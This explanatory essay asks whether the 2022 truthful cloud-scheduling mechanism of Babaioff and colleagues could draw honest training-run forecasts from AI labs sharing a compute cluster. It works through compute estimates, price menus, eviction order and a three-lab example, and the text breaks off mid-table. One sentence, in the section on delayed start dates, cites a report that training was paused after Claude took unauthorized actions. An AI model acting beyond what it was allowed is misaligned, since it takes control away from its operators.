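# Can a truthful online scheduling mechanism elicit honest forecasts of planned training runs from AI labs sharing a compute cluster?

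## What an advance report of a training run contains, and why a provider would want it

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, need tens of thousands of specialised chips at once. Many rent them from a compute provider, a firm that owns data centres and sells time on the hardware. A provider has to decide months ahead what to build and whom to promise it to, and its customers know most about future demand.

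When one party has information that another needs, a standard approach in economics and computer science is to look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. *Truthful Online Scheduling of Cloud Workloads under Uncertainty* (Babaioff, Lempel and colleagues, 2022) gives such rules for a cloud scheduler, the system that decides whose job runs when. Customers describe their jobs in advance and gain almost nothing by lying. Could a provider use such rules to collect reliable forecasts of training runs from AI labs that share its chips and may have reasons to hide or inflate their plans?

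### The size of a training run

A training run is one continuous job in which a developer trains an AI model on many chips. The model learns from a vast amount of data, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

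operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives this formula and treats 30% as a reasonable baseline. *DES-LOC* (2025) cites systems research that reached 50% on models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as 989.4 trillion operations per second, or about 10¹⁵.

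Take 50,000 such chips at 40% utilisation for 60 days, which is 5,184,000 seconds:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

Each extra day adds about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. These figures are easy to get slightly wrong. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a customer needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations, but that would give 1.6 × 10²⁶, and 57 days would be enough.

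A lab can also calculate the total from the size of its model and the amount of training data. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU AI Act, distinguishes this method from estimates based on hardware. The method uses a rule of thumb, also found in *DES-LOC*, that the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. A trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give roughly 10²⁶ operations. Once a lab has fixed its model and data, the length of the run depends on how many chips it gets and how well it uses them. At 30% utilisation the run in the example takes 80 days, and at 50% it takes 48. That difference of about a month depends on utilisation, which the lab's engineers can estimate in advance and the provider mostly can't.

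The example is large but not extreme. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI lab Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, a Chinese technology news report). The biggest runs are probably well above that. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large run would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would occupy about 480,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

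### What a forecast would state

A provider planning for the run in the example would want to know when it starts, how many chips it needs and for how long, how sure the lab is of these details, and what the run is for. Babaioff and colleagues have customers submit a similar report, called a statement of work, which gives the number of chips, the probability of each combination of start date and duration, and the value to the customer of finishing by each date. The provider can afterwards check some parts of such a report much more fully than others.

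| Part of the forecast | Example | What the provider can see later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | The number it assigned and billed |
| Start date | 1 March | When the chips began work, but not when the lab was ready |
| Duration | 60 days | The actual length, if the run goes ahead |
| Confidence | Even odds of a six-week delay | One outcome, which fits almost any stated odds |
| Purpose | Training a new flagship model | Signs that a large training job is running, but not the code or data |
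| Value by completion date | Falls with each week of delay | Nothing direct |

A provider can check the first row and most of the third against billing records, which Heim and colleagues judge very hard for a customer to falsify. The confidence row is harder to check. If a lab puts the chance of a March start at 70% and the run starts in May, the forecast may still have been a good one. Only a long series of forecasts would show whether things the lab calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and a lab may start just a few runs of this size in a year.

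An outsider can conclude little from a delayed start date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, which he heads, had delayed pretraining (the first and main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quotes the passage, asked whether anybody could tell this delay from the ordinary gap between runs. Similarly, a provider holding an earlier forecast of a November start could not tell from the idle chips whether the forecast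 had been honest and overtaken by events or the lab had padded it from the beginning.

Honestly reported plans also change for reasons nobody could have forecast. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one such interruption. A missed date is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and a rule that treats every miss as a lie would mostly punish labs for bad luck.

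### Planning capacity and warning a regulator

The most obvious use of a forecast is to plan capacity, and the sums involved are large. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a provider sets aside 50,000 chips for a run that is then delayed by six weeks, it has 2.1 million chip-days to fill at short notice, or 70% of what the run will use.

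The odds therefore matter as well as the date. Suppose a lab's run needs 60 days, and the lab is equally likely to be ready on 1 March or six weeks later. A fixed reservation that covers both start dates has to last 102 days. A provider that knows the odds can sell the other 42 days to customers with smaller jobs and more flexible deadlines. Babaioff and colleagues give a more extreme example and conclude that forcing customers to request fixed blocks of time can waste much of the value a cluster could produce.

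The other use of an advance report is to warn a regulator. AI development happens mostly inside private companies, and governments largely rely on what those companies report about themselves. Heim and colleagues consider this reliance shaky because the incentive to obscure the facts is growing. Computing power is easier to track than most of what goes into a model. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is detectable and quantifiable, and they discuss requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report large amounts of training compute. Some labs also want more openness. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute, so that governments and the public can follow what it does. An advance report would add time, because a regulator that hears of a 60-day run two months beforehand can ask questions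 about the plan before the model is finished.

A scheduler and a regulator need different information about a run. The scheduler doesn't need to know the run's purpose, and the statement of work has no field for it. The regulator cares about the purpose and total operations, but very little about how much a week's delay would hurt the lab.

They also give the customer different reasons to be accurate. If only the scheduler reads the forecast, the lab's interests overlap considerably with the provider's, because a lab that gives the wrong date risks having no chips when it needs them. If a regulator also reads it, and some duty begins at 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI, the lab may have a reason to understate the run. The run in the example is just over that threshold, and reporting 57 days instead of 60 would lower its total to 9.85 × 10²⁵. The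 scheduler could probably absorb a three-day error, but the regulator would lose the whole report.

Rivals could also see the forecast if it leaks or the law makes it public. Labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, and McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". None of these examples concerns start dates in particular. But Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor would presumably like to know the month in which the next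 big run begins.

An outside stake is a gain or loss that a report causes outside the scheduler's own prices and allocations. Such a stake may lead a lab to understate a run to avoid attention, or to announce one early to look further ahead than it is.

### Truthful rules and informative reports

A lab's private information is what it knows about its plans that the provider doesn't. A mechanism is a fixed set of rules that turns participants' reports into allocations and payments. The best-known simple example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

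Suppose a provider auctions a single 60-day slot on its cluster, and the slot is worth $10 million to one lab. If the best rival bid is $7 million, any bid above that wins the slot for $7 million and leaves the lab $3 million better off, while a lower bid forfeits that gain. If the best rival bid is $12 million, an honest bid loses and the lab pays nothing. It could win only by bidding above $12 million and paying $2 million more than the slot is worth to it. The auction is truthful, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

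Practical rules often fall slightly short of this. Suppose the provider adds a fee that rises with the winner's own bid but never exceeds $10,000. A lab can then save up to $10,000 by bidding below its true value. A mechanism is epsilon-truthful if misreporting can gain a participant at most epsilon, which is $10,000 in this auction. Babaioff and colleagues prove a guarantee of this type for their scheduler. It holds whatever the other customers report and however their jobs turn out, but it averages over the uncertain start and length of the customer's own job. It limits only gains in the value of the finished job minus the payment, not gains from an outside stake.

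A strict incentive requires an honest report to do better than every other report, not merely as well. In the earlier example with a rival bid of $7 million, the honest bid of $10 million wins the slot for $7 million, but so would a bid of $8 million or $50 million. A lab that values the slot at only $4 million loses with its honest bid and would also lose with a bid of zero. Bidders normally have a reason to be careful because they don't know the rival bids. If the highest rival bid might be $9 million, a lab that bids $8 million risks losing a slot it values at $10 million, so honesty is strictly better on average. A lab that is certain to win or certain to lose has no such reason to report its value accurately.

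The gap between a truthful mechanism and useful reports can be much wider with forecasts. Suppose a provider rents out chips at a fixed price, first come, first served, and asks every lab for a forecast but never uses the answers. This mechanism is truthful because no lab can gain by misreporting, but the forecasts would be close to worthless. A good forecast takes engineers' time and creates a written record that might leak, so a lab can avoid both, at no disadvantage, by writing only "probably spring".

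A rule can remove a lab's reasons to lie without giving it a reason to be informative. The 2022 scheduler is better than the drawer, because it uses each statement of work to choose start times, and a careless statement can get the customer a worse slot. But a customer pays nothing for a job that never receives chips. To encourage accuracy, a mechanism has to make the lab lose more from a poor forecast than it gains by saving effort and keeping its plans secret. The lab that wrote 57 days, for example, would have to lose more by leaving out three days than it gains by staying below the reporting line.

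## The 2022 cloud scheduling mechanism: prices, start times and evictions

Babaioff and colleagues designed a scheduler in which a customer's forecast determines when its job starts and what it costs. Truthful schedulers had existed for almost twenty years by then, but they did not use forecasts, because customers described a job only once it was ready to run.

### Earlier truthful schedulers

An online scheduler assigns chips as jobs arrive, without knowing which jobs will come next. This rules out the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme, the standard extension of the second-price auction to many goods. *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* explains that the scheme has to compute the best possible allocation, which an online scheduler generally can't do.

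Simpler rules are easy to manipulate. *Mechanism Design for Online Real-Time Scheduling* (Porter, 2004) describes a job that needs four hours on a single processor and has to finish by hour 5.5. Under a 1992 algorithm that works well with honest customers, the job is nearly done at hour 4.8 when a longer job with no time to spare arrives and takes the processor. If the owner of the first job falsely claims a deadline of 4.7, the algorithm treats the job as urgent, starts it at hour 0.7 and finishes it before the longer job arrives.

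In Porter's model, customers can submit a job late, inflate its length, or misstate its value or deadline. His mechanism always runs the job with the highest priority, which is its declared value plus a bonus that grows with the time it has already spent on the processor. The owner of a finished job pays the lowest value they could have declared and still had the job finished, much like the winner of a second-price auction. Owners get their results only at the deadline they declared, so they gain nothing by claiming a deadline later than the real one.

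Computer scientists judge such rules by their competitive ratio. A scheduler with a ratio of 5 always completes jobs worth at least a fifth of what a scheduler with perfect foresight would have completed. If k is the highest value per hour of any job divided by the lowest, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than (1 + √k)², even with honest customers. Porter's truthful mechanism achieves (1 + √k)² + 1, which is only slightly worse (5 instead of 4 when k = 1, and 122 instead of 121 when k = 100). Porter also proved that no truthful deterministic mechanism can do better unless it sometimes pays its customers.

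His scheduler can still drop a half-finished job for a better one shortly before the deadline, which is a problem for business customers. *Truthful Online Scheduling with Commitments* (Azar, Kalp-Shaltiel and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheduler that commits earlier. A fixed number of job-lengths before the deadline, it either rejects the job or guarantees that it will finish and states the price. If the decision comes two job-lengths ahead, the owner of a 10-day job learns it 20 days before the deadline and can still look for another provider if the job is rejected. To decide, the scheduler runs each job on a simulated server, with an earlier deadline and a longer running time, and accepts only the jobs that finish there.

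The promise requires a lot of slack. The time between a job's arrival and its deadline has to be more than 12 times the job's length with one server, and about 140 times with several. A 60-day training run would therefore need a window of almost two years with one server, or 23 years with several. These constants come from a worst-case proof, and a real scheduler could presumably manage with less.

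Both Porter and Azar's group assume that customers know how long their jobs will take. *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (Chawla, Devanur and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption, and its scheduler stays truthful when nobody knows a job's length until it ends. But its customers also first appear when their jobs do. None of these schedulers lets a lab announce in December a run that might be ready in March or slip to April.

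### What the customer submits and what the scheduler announces

The 2022 model has a cluster of C identical chips and divides time into rounds, which could be hours or weeks. Each job must run without interruption on a fixed number of chips, no more or fewer. Its owner submits the statement of work before the job is ready, knowing the odds of each arrival time (when the job is ready to start) and duration but not the outcome. *A Truthful Mechanism for Value-Based Scheduling in Cloud Computing*, by Jain, Menache and colleagues, had already let customers state a value for each due date, so the odds are the new part of the 2022 model.

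Before it reads the statement, the scheduler announces a price menu covering every combination of start time, number of chips and duration. Each price comes with an estimated probability of failure, which is the chance that the scheduler will have to remove the job before it finishes. Longer jobs and jobs with more chips never have a lower price or a lower estimated risk. Prices can rise but never fall as other customers submit statements, so waiting can't make the same slot cheaper.

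The customer pays only if the job finishes. The bill is the menu price for the job's actual start time and duration, using the prices in effect on the day of submission. If a lab expects a run to take 60 days and it takes 70, the lab pays the 70-day price from that menu. The customer pays nothing for a job that the scheduler removes or for a phantom job, which the customer never intends to run.

The menu comes before the statement, so the statement cannot change the prices its author faces. Likewise, a bid in the second-price auction cannot change the price its bidder faces.

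### The launch plan

With the menu in place, the scheduler picks a launch plan, a binding rule that gives a start time for every possible arrival time. A plan might start the run on 15 March if it is ready on 1 March, start it at once if it is ready on 12 April, and not run it at all if it is ready after June. The scheduler picks the plan with the highest expected gain for the customer:

expected gain of plan L = average over (a, d) of [1 − F(s, c, d)] × [V(s + d) − π(s, c, d)], where s = L(a)

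Here a is the arrival time, d the duration and c the number of chips. The plan L sets a start time s based on the arrival time. F is the estimated probability of failure, V is the value of finishing at time s + d, and π is the menu price. The average uses the probabilities the customer reported. If the scheduler gets information about the duration when the job arrives, the plan can also use it.

For example, a lab might have a 60-day run ready on 1 March. Finishing it without delay is worth $400 million to the lab, and each week of delay costs the lab $30 million. The menu offers an immediate start at a high price, or a start two weeks later, when the cluster is emptier, at half that price.

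| Start | Price | Risk of failure | Value if finished | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | $240 million | 2% | $400 million | 0.98 × 160 = $156.8 million |
| 15 March | $120 million | 1% | $340 million | 0.99 × 220 = $217.8 million |

The scheduler makes the lab wait. Suppose the lab tries to get an earlier start by claiming that each week of delay costs $80 million. A run starting on 15 March would then appear to be worth only $240 million, and the expected gain from waiting would appear to drop to $118.8 million, so the scheduler starts the run on 1 March. The lab's real expected gain is $156.8 million, $61 million less than if it had reported honestly.

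### Removing the newest job first

The scheduler commits capacity based on probabilities, so sometimes more jobs are ready than the cluster can hold. Spare capacity makes this rare, but it will eventually happen if the scheduler runs for years. The scheduler then has to evict jobs, stopping them and taking back their chips. In the model, an evicted job never restarts and is worth nothing to its owner.

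When jobs need more chips than the cluster has, the scheduler evicts the most recently submitted job, then the next most recent, until the rest fit. Suppose a cluster has 100 chips, and customers submit a 40-chip job in each of January, February and March. If all three jobs need chips in June, the scheduler evicts the March job, even if it has been running since May and the others are only about to begin. Babaioff and colleagues reject the simplest rule, which is to evict every job, because a customer who suspected that the cluster was nearly full could gain by misdescribing its job so that it finished before the eviction.

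This order fixes a job's risk on the day its owner submits it. Because the scheduler removes later jobs first, a job loses its chips only if it and the jobs submitted before it need more than the cluster has. The probability of failure for a given start time, size and duration therefore depends only on the statements and events up to the day of submission (Lemma 3.1 in the paper), and the scheduler can announce it along with the price. If later customers could endanger earlier jobs, the risk would depend on statements not yet made, and a launch plan that looked best in January might be a poor one by March. Chawla and colleagues rely on a similar property, which they call "order respecting", where a job's slot and price depend only on jobs that arrived before it.

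To estimate the risk, the scheduler simulates the future many times. In each simulation, it draws an arrival time and a duration for every job already booked and checks whether the new job would survive. The paper's appendix gives a formula for the number of simulations. With durations of up to 12 weeks, a horizon of 52 weeks, and estimates accurate to one percentage point for 99% of jobs, the formula gives about 221,000 simulations for each combination of start time and duration, which a data centre could easily run.

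The eviction rule can also be harsh, because it applies to every scheduled job, including those that aren't due to start for months. If too many jobs need chips in June, the newest customer can lose a slot in October, even though cancelling it frees no chips in June. Babaioff and colleagues say that evicting future jobs isn't necessary for dealing with the overload but is crucial to their analysis. In a footnote, they add that a real provider might spare jobs that haven't started. That would disturb the incentives, though customers might find it hard to work out a profitable lie.

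### Why a false statement does not pay

Suppose the announced risks are exactly right. A customer that asks for fewer chips than its job needs gets nothing, because the job can't run. If it asks for more, its price and risk can only rise or stay the same, so it should state the true number. Its real expected gain from any launch plan then depends on the menu and the real job, and the rest of its statement only determines which plan the scheduler picks. If the statement is honest, the scheduler picks the plan that is best for the customer, so the customer can't gain by lying.

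Because the announced risks are estimates, a customer may be able to gain a little by misreporting. Let μ be a limit on the average error in the probability of failure, and H the most that any finished job can be worth. Errors of that size can raise or lower a plan's estimated value by up to μH. At worst, the scheduler overrates the plan it picks by μH and underrates the best plan by the same amount, which leaves the customer 2μH short of the best plan. By Theorem 3.2, this is the most the customer could gain by misreporting. If the most valuable job is worth $400 million and the estimates are off by a tenth of a percentage point on average, the limit is $800,000.

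Theorem 3.2 assumes that customers care only about their average gain and consider each job separately. It compares only the statements that a customer could submit on the same day, so it puts no limit on what a customer might gain by waiting. The rising prices and the eviction order give customers a reason to submit early, but a lab that would rather keep its plans quiet for another month has to weigh secrecy against its place in the queue.

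### Odds that cost nothing to get wrong

Babaioff and colleagues point out that the scheduler can compute a launch plan by finding the best start time separately for each possible arrival time. The probability of an arrival time therefore does not affect the start time the job gets if it arrives then.

The table above shows the calculation for a run that is ready on 1 March. A lab that is 90% sure of that date but reports 10% gets the same start date, price and risk of eviction as if it had reported 90%. The price is the same because the lab pays for the start time and duration that actually occurred. The lab only has to give every date that might matter a probability above zero.

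The mechanism gives a lab no strict incentive to state arrival odds honestly. Babaioff and colleagues don't discuss this consequence, but it follows directly from their formula. A lab has more reason to be careful about the odds of different durations, because a run that may last longer than planned faces higher prices and a higher risk, and the scheduler takes these into account when it chooses a start time. But one version of the mechanism assumes that the scheduler learns the duration as soon as the job arrives. The scheduler can then choose a start time for each pair of arrival time and duration, so none of the stated probabilities affects the lab that stated them.

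The odds do affect other customers, because the scheduler uses them to set later prices and to simulate later customers' risk of eviction. If earlier labs fill in their odds carelessly, the estimates get worse for everyone who submits after them, and the limit of 2μH rises with the error. This is a problem for capacity planning, since the provider wants to know how likely a March start is.

### From uncertain jobs to expected load

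Theorem 3.2 holds for any prices that follow the rules described so far, even very bad prices. To find good prices, Babaioff and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which nothing is uncertain. They split each uncertain job into fractions. For example, a run of 50,000 chips for 60 days that is equally likely to start on 1 March or 12 April becomes two runs of 25,000 chips, one starting on each date. Together, the two runs use 25,000 chips for the first 42 days, 50,000 for the 18 days when they overlap, and 25,000 for the last 42 days. The total is 3 million chip-days, the same as for the real run. In this easier problem, only the expected load has to fit within the cluster, so the scheduler never has to evict anyone.

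The real scheduler runs an algorithm for the easier problem in the background and uses its prices. It runs this algorithm as if the cluster were smaller by a fraction ε/10, where ε is a small number the provider chooses. It also treats any estimated risk of failure up to ε/10 as zero. As long as the risks stay that low, the customer's best launch plan is one the background algorithm could also have chosen. When the cluster is so full that the background algorithm would not have chosen that plan, the scheduler imposes the plan on it, and it continues from there. The background algorithm must therefore still work when the scheduler overrides some of its decisions.

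This works only if the real load stays close to the expected load, as it does with many small jobs. If 10,000 one-chip jobs each have a 50% chance of running in a given week, the expected load is 5,000 chips, and the real load will typically be within 50 or 100 of that. A single 10,000-chip job with the same chance of running has the same expected load, but the real load is either zero or 10,000 chips.

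Theorem 4.1 therefore requires the cluster to be much larger than any one job:

C > constant × C_m × (1/ε²) × log(1/ε + S_m)

C_m is the number of chips that the largest job needs, and S_m is the longest that any job can take to finish after submission and still be worth anything. If the condition holds, the gain from misreporting is at most some multiple of εH, and the uncertainty reduces the value that the background algorithm guarantees by only a small fraction.

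With ε = 0.1 and S_m = 52 weeks, the right-hand side is about 413 times the largest job, not counting the constant. The paper doesn't give the constant, but it is unlikely to be small, because the scheduler keeps only ε/10 of the cluster in reserve and the number of jobs needed for random differences to average out within a margin grows with the inverse square of that margin. If one training run fills a large part of the cluster, the condition is far from met.

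Limiting the gain from misreporting more strictly requires a much larger cluster. Treating small risks as zero can put the estimates off by up to ε/10, which by Theorem 3.2 allows a gain from misreporting of up to εH/5. If jobs are worth between 1 and 100 and ε is 0.1, that limit is 2, twice the value of the least valuable job. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the limit to 0.2, but the cluster then has to be about 50,000 times as large as the largest job, again leaving out the constant.

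Much of the proof deals with the danger that evictions lead to more evictions. A cluster that is too full this week will probably be nearly full next week, so one overload could in principle set off a long series of them. Lemma 4.3 bounds the chance that a new job faces a high risk of failure, and the bound doesn't get worse as the scheduler handles more jobs or runs for more years.

### A price that rises with bookings

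For the background algorithm, Babaioff and colleagues give a simple price rule. If customers have already booked y chips for a certain week, counting uncertain jobs at their expected load, the price of one more chip for that week is

p(y) = (4 × H × D_m)^(y/C) ÷ (2 × D_m)

D_m is the longest possible job duration. A job's total price is the sum of the weekly prices for all the chips it uses. The paper scales job values to lie between 1 and H. For jobs with many chips, the proof works only if the value per chip lies in that range, as in the following example.

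Let the most valuable job be worth 100 per chip and the longest last 12 weeks. The rule becomes 4,800^(y/C) ÷ 24:

| Share of the cluster booked | Price of one chip for one week | Price of one chip for 12 such weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 35 |
| 75% | 24 | 288 |
| 100% | 200 | 2,400 |

In an empty cluster, 12 weeks cost half of what the least valuable job is worth, so any customer can afford them. When the cluster is full, a single week costs twice what the most valuable job is worth, so nobody buys. In between, the price doubles each time customers book another 8% of the cluster. The proof requires that no job more than doubles the price, so with these numbers no job may use more than about 8% of the chips. Customers can also tell from the prices how full each week is, and may be able to infer their rivals' bookings.

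Under this rule, long jobs are priced out at lower levels of booking than short ones. A 12-week job worth the full 100 per chip is priced out once the weeks it needs are about 63% booked, while a one-week job of the same value can still get chips at 91%. A 12-week job worth 10 per chip is priced out at 35%. The scheduler is holding chips back for better jobs that may never come. That is sensible if it has to do tolerably well against any possible series of customers, but a provider would probably object to leaving two thirds of its chips idle.

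### How much value the schedule guarantees

The price rule belongs to what Babaioff and colleagues call the adversarial variant, which assumes the worst about which statements customers submit and when, although each job still follows its stated odds. The competitive ratio is then of the order of log(D_m × H). The constants in the proof give 6 × ln(4 × H × D_m) + 6 for the easier problem, or about 57 in the example. Completed jobs are therefore worth at least 1/57 of what perfect foresight would have achieved, minus a little for the uncertainty. This is a worst-case bound, and normal performance would presumably be far better.

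The argument behind it is that the schedule does well whether prices are low or high. If the price of a week stays low, any customer whose job the ideal schedule would have run then could have afforded the slot, so they must have found something nearly as good. If the price has climbed, customers must have bought a lot of chips at rising prices, so the jobs already booked are valuable. Azar and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Canetti and Irani that, when deadlines are tight, the ratio of any online scheduler has to grow as job values or lengths become more unequal.

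In the stochastic variant, the provider knows the distribution from which each customer's statement is drawn. Each statement contains odds, so this is a distribution over sets of odds. The scheduler must also learn a job's duration when the job arrives. Under these assumptions, the competitive ratio is a constant independent of H and D_m, though the paper doesn't give its value.

This mechanism calculates prices differently. The scheduler computes the best schedule on average, divides it into bundles of chips and weeks, and prices each bundle at half its expected value. If a bundle sells, the payments cover at least half of that value. If it stays available, the customers who would have used it could have bought it at that price, so whatever they chose instead must have been at least as good for them. In both cases, the mechanism preserves at least half the value of the divided schedule.

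A provider with thousands of customers who run similar jobs every week could estimate such distributions from its records. It would have much less data on a lab that starts a few large runs a year, each bigger than the last. *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* (2025) shows that, in a related problem, a single sample from each distribution is enough to set prices that yield close to the best possible total value. But a sample from last year's distribution may not help much if the lab's plans have since changed completely.

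### Theorems without a deployment

Babaioff and colleagues presented these results at the ACM Web Conference in April 2022. The results are all theorems, and the paper reports no experiments or deployment. They had in mind training pipelines that companies run roughly every hour or every week. They suggest that in practice a prediction engine inside the platform would estimate the probabilities from earlier runs, so customers wouldn't have to write them down. The provider would have to make sure that customers had no reason to mislead the engine. The paper leaves open how to guarantee this.

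The 2022 paper also leaves for later work jobs that can run on a varying number of chips and jobs that can pause and resume. Large training runs can often do both to some extent, because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model. An evicted run would lose some time and a few days of work, whereas the paper's model treats the eviction as a total loss. More recent research has moved towards schedulers that learn from data. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation (2026)* trains a neural network to allocate limited capacity, and builds it so that its decisions always respond in the right direction to the reported value, duration and demand, which truthful pricing requires.

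Google uses a very different mechanism. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal market that divides several hundred thousand AI chips among the company's teams. Each team receives an income of credits, an automated bidder spends them on jobs currently waiting, and the market updates prices about once a minute. In a comparison of two pools of similar size, market customers kept 93% of the chips occupied on average, compared with 75% under fixed allocations.

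Teams in this market don't submit forecasts. Sivan and colleagues call it "highly questionable" that planners can predict a whole quarter's chip needs with reasonable accuracy, because demand ranges from scheduled training runs to sudden bursts before demos and conference deadlines. In exchange for this flexibility, no team can count on keeping its chips. They consider that acceptable for exploratory work and for most training jobs, which tolerate interruptions better than live services do. A lab that needs to keep 50,000 chips together for 60 days would need a stronger guarantee.

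## Three labs on one cluster: where the mechanism's guarantee stops

Suppose three AI labs share a cluster of 100,000 identical chips, and the provider runs the 2022 mechanism on it. Each lab plans one training run.

| Lab | Chips | Duration | Value if finished without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 12 weeks | $400 million |
| B | 40,000 | 10 weeks | $200 million |
| C | 30,000 | 8 weeks | $240 million |

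The cluster can fit any two of these runs at once, but not all three. Babaioff and colleagues had much smaller jobs in mind and don't work through a case like this one, so the figures below come from applying their formulas to it. The price rule keeps its earlier settings, with the most valuable job worth 100 units per chip and the longest lasting 12 weeks. One unit is now $80 per chip, which puts the runs of Labs A and C at the top of the scale.

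### Three jobs are too few to average out

The theorem that promises a good schedule needs a cluster far larger than any single job. With ε = 0.1 and a planning horizon of 100 weeks, the required ratio is

(1/0.1²) × log(1/0.1 + 100) = 100 × log(110) ≈ 470

and the unstated constant comes on top. Here the ratio is 2. To satisfy the condition, the provider would need about 23.5 million chips, or would have to turn away every job that uses more than about 210. One can also hold the ratio at 2 and ask which ε would satisfy the formula. The answer is about 1.5, and since the theorem allows a gain from misreporting in proportion to εH, it would then allow a lab to gain more than the most valuable run is worth.

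Large jobs mainly damage the schedule. They don't in themselves make lying profitable, because the limit on the gain from lying comes from a separate theorem that has no size condition. That limit is 2μH, where μ is the average error in the announced risks of eviction and H is the top job value.

For example, suppose Lab A has booked 50,000 chips and Lab B 40,000 on a cluster of 100,000. Each lab's run is equally likely to be ready in March or in June, independently of the other, so the scheduler counts half of each booking towards March. Lab C then books 30,000 chips for March with certainty, which brings the expected load to 75,000. The actual load will be 30,000, 70,000, 80,000 or 120,000, depending on which of the other two labs are ready. One time in four, both are ready in March, and the scheduler evicts Lab C because its booking is the newest.

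The price rule also no longer prevents overbooking of the last free chips. In the proof, a single week costs more than any job is worth once fewer chips remain than the largest job needs. On this cluster, that point comes when half the chips are booked, but a week then costs only 2.9 per chip, while the best jobs are worth 100. Even with 90,000 chips booked, a week costs about 86, so a one-week job worth 100 per chip could afford 30,000 chips when only 10,000 are free. Only the announced risk of eviction, which would be 100%, keeps that job out.

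*Welfare Maximization with Production Costs* (2014) shows how quickly the guarantee from this type of pricing weakens when there are few units to sell. It analyses a similar rule, in which a seller has k copies of each good and raises the price exponentially as they sell. Up to a constant factor, the competitive ratio is k × ((2mρ)^(1/k) − 1), where m is the number of goods and ρ is the highest value divided by the lowest. If the goods are 12 weeks of compute and ρ is 100, the formula gives about 8 for a cluster split into very many blocks, 12 for ten blocks and 96 for two. The rule remains truthful however few copies there are, so the loss is again in the quality of the schedule.

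In the limit of 2μH, H is now the value of a frontier training run, here $400 million. With ε = 0.1, the scheduler treats risks of up to 1% as zero, which alone allows a gain of up to $8 million, a small amount relative to the run's value. The other labs' delays can cause larger errors. Each statement of work describes only its own job, so the scheduler has to treat the delays of Labs A and B as independent. If both are waiting for data from the same supplier, they will be ready together, and the real chance of a clash in March is 50%, twice the announced 25%.

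Suppose Lab C knows this. Its eight-week run would cost about $36 million if it started in March. Starting in September, when the cluster is empty, would cost less than $1 million but reduce the run's value to $140 million.

| Start | Gain if finished | Expected gain at the announced risk | Expected gain at the real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $204 million | 0.75 × 204 = $153 million | 0.5 × 204 = $102 million |
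| September | $139 million | $139 million | $139 million |

If Lab C reports honestly, it gets the March start. If it instead claims that a prompt finish is worth only $200 million, the scheduler chooses September and Lab C is $37 million better off. That gain is well within the limit, which is $200 million for an error of 25 percentage points. Lab C would have a reason to understate the value of a prompt finish even if all three labs had given honest odds.

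### What the launch plan tests

Only some errors in a statement of work can hurt the lab that makes them. Misstating the probability of an arrival time can't, because the scheduler chooses a start for each arrival time separately, and the stated probability multiplies the value of every option for that time by the same number, which leaves the choice unchanged.

The odds Lab A reports can still hurt Lab B. If Lab A puts the chance of a March start at 10%, the scheduler counts 5,000 chips and quotes Lab B about $2 million for ten weeks from March. If Lab A puts it at 90%, the quote is about $60 million. The mechanism neither rewards nor penalizes Lab A for choosing the higher figure, so even a small outside stake could decide what it reports.

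The odds of different durations do affect the lab's own plan, but only when they cross certain thresholds. Suppose a crowded period begins in eight weeks. If Lab A starts at once, it gains $200 million if the run takes 8 weeks and loses $100 million if it takes 12, because the last four weeks are so expensive. If it waits, it gains $120 million either way. Starting at once is better when the chance of a short run is above 73%. A lab that believes the chance is 80% can report 75% or 99% and get the same result, so its report shows only whether its estimate is above or below 73%.

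The mechanism tests total value just as loosely. In the earlier choice between 1 March and 15 March, a lab could add $1 billion to the value it reports for each completion date and the scheduler would still choose 15 March. The lab only has to get the difference in value between the two dates right.

| Entry | What a false entry does to the lab |
|---|---|
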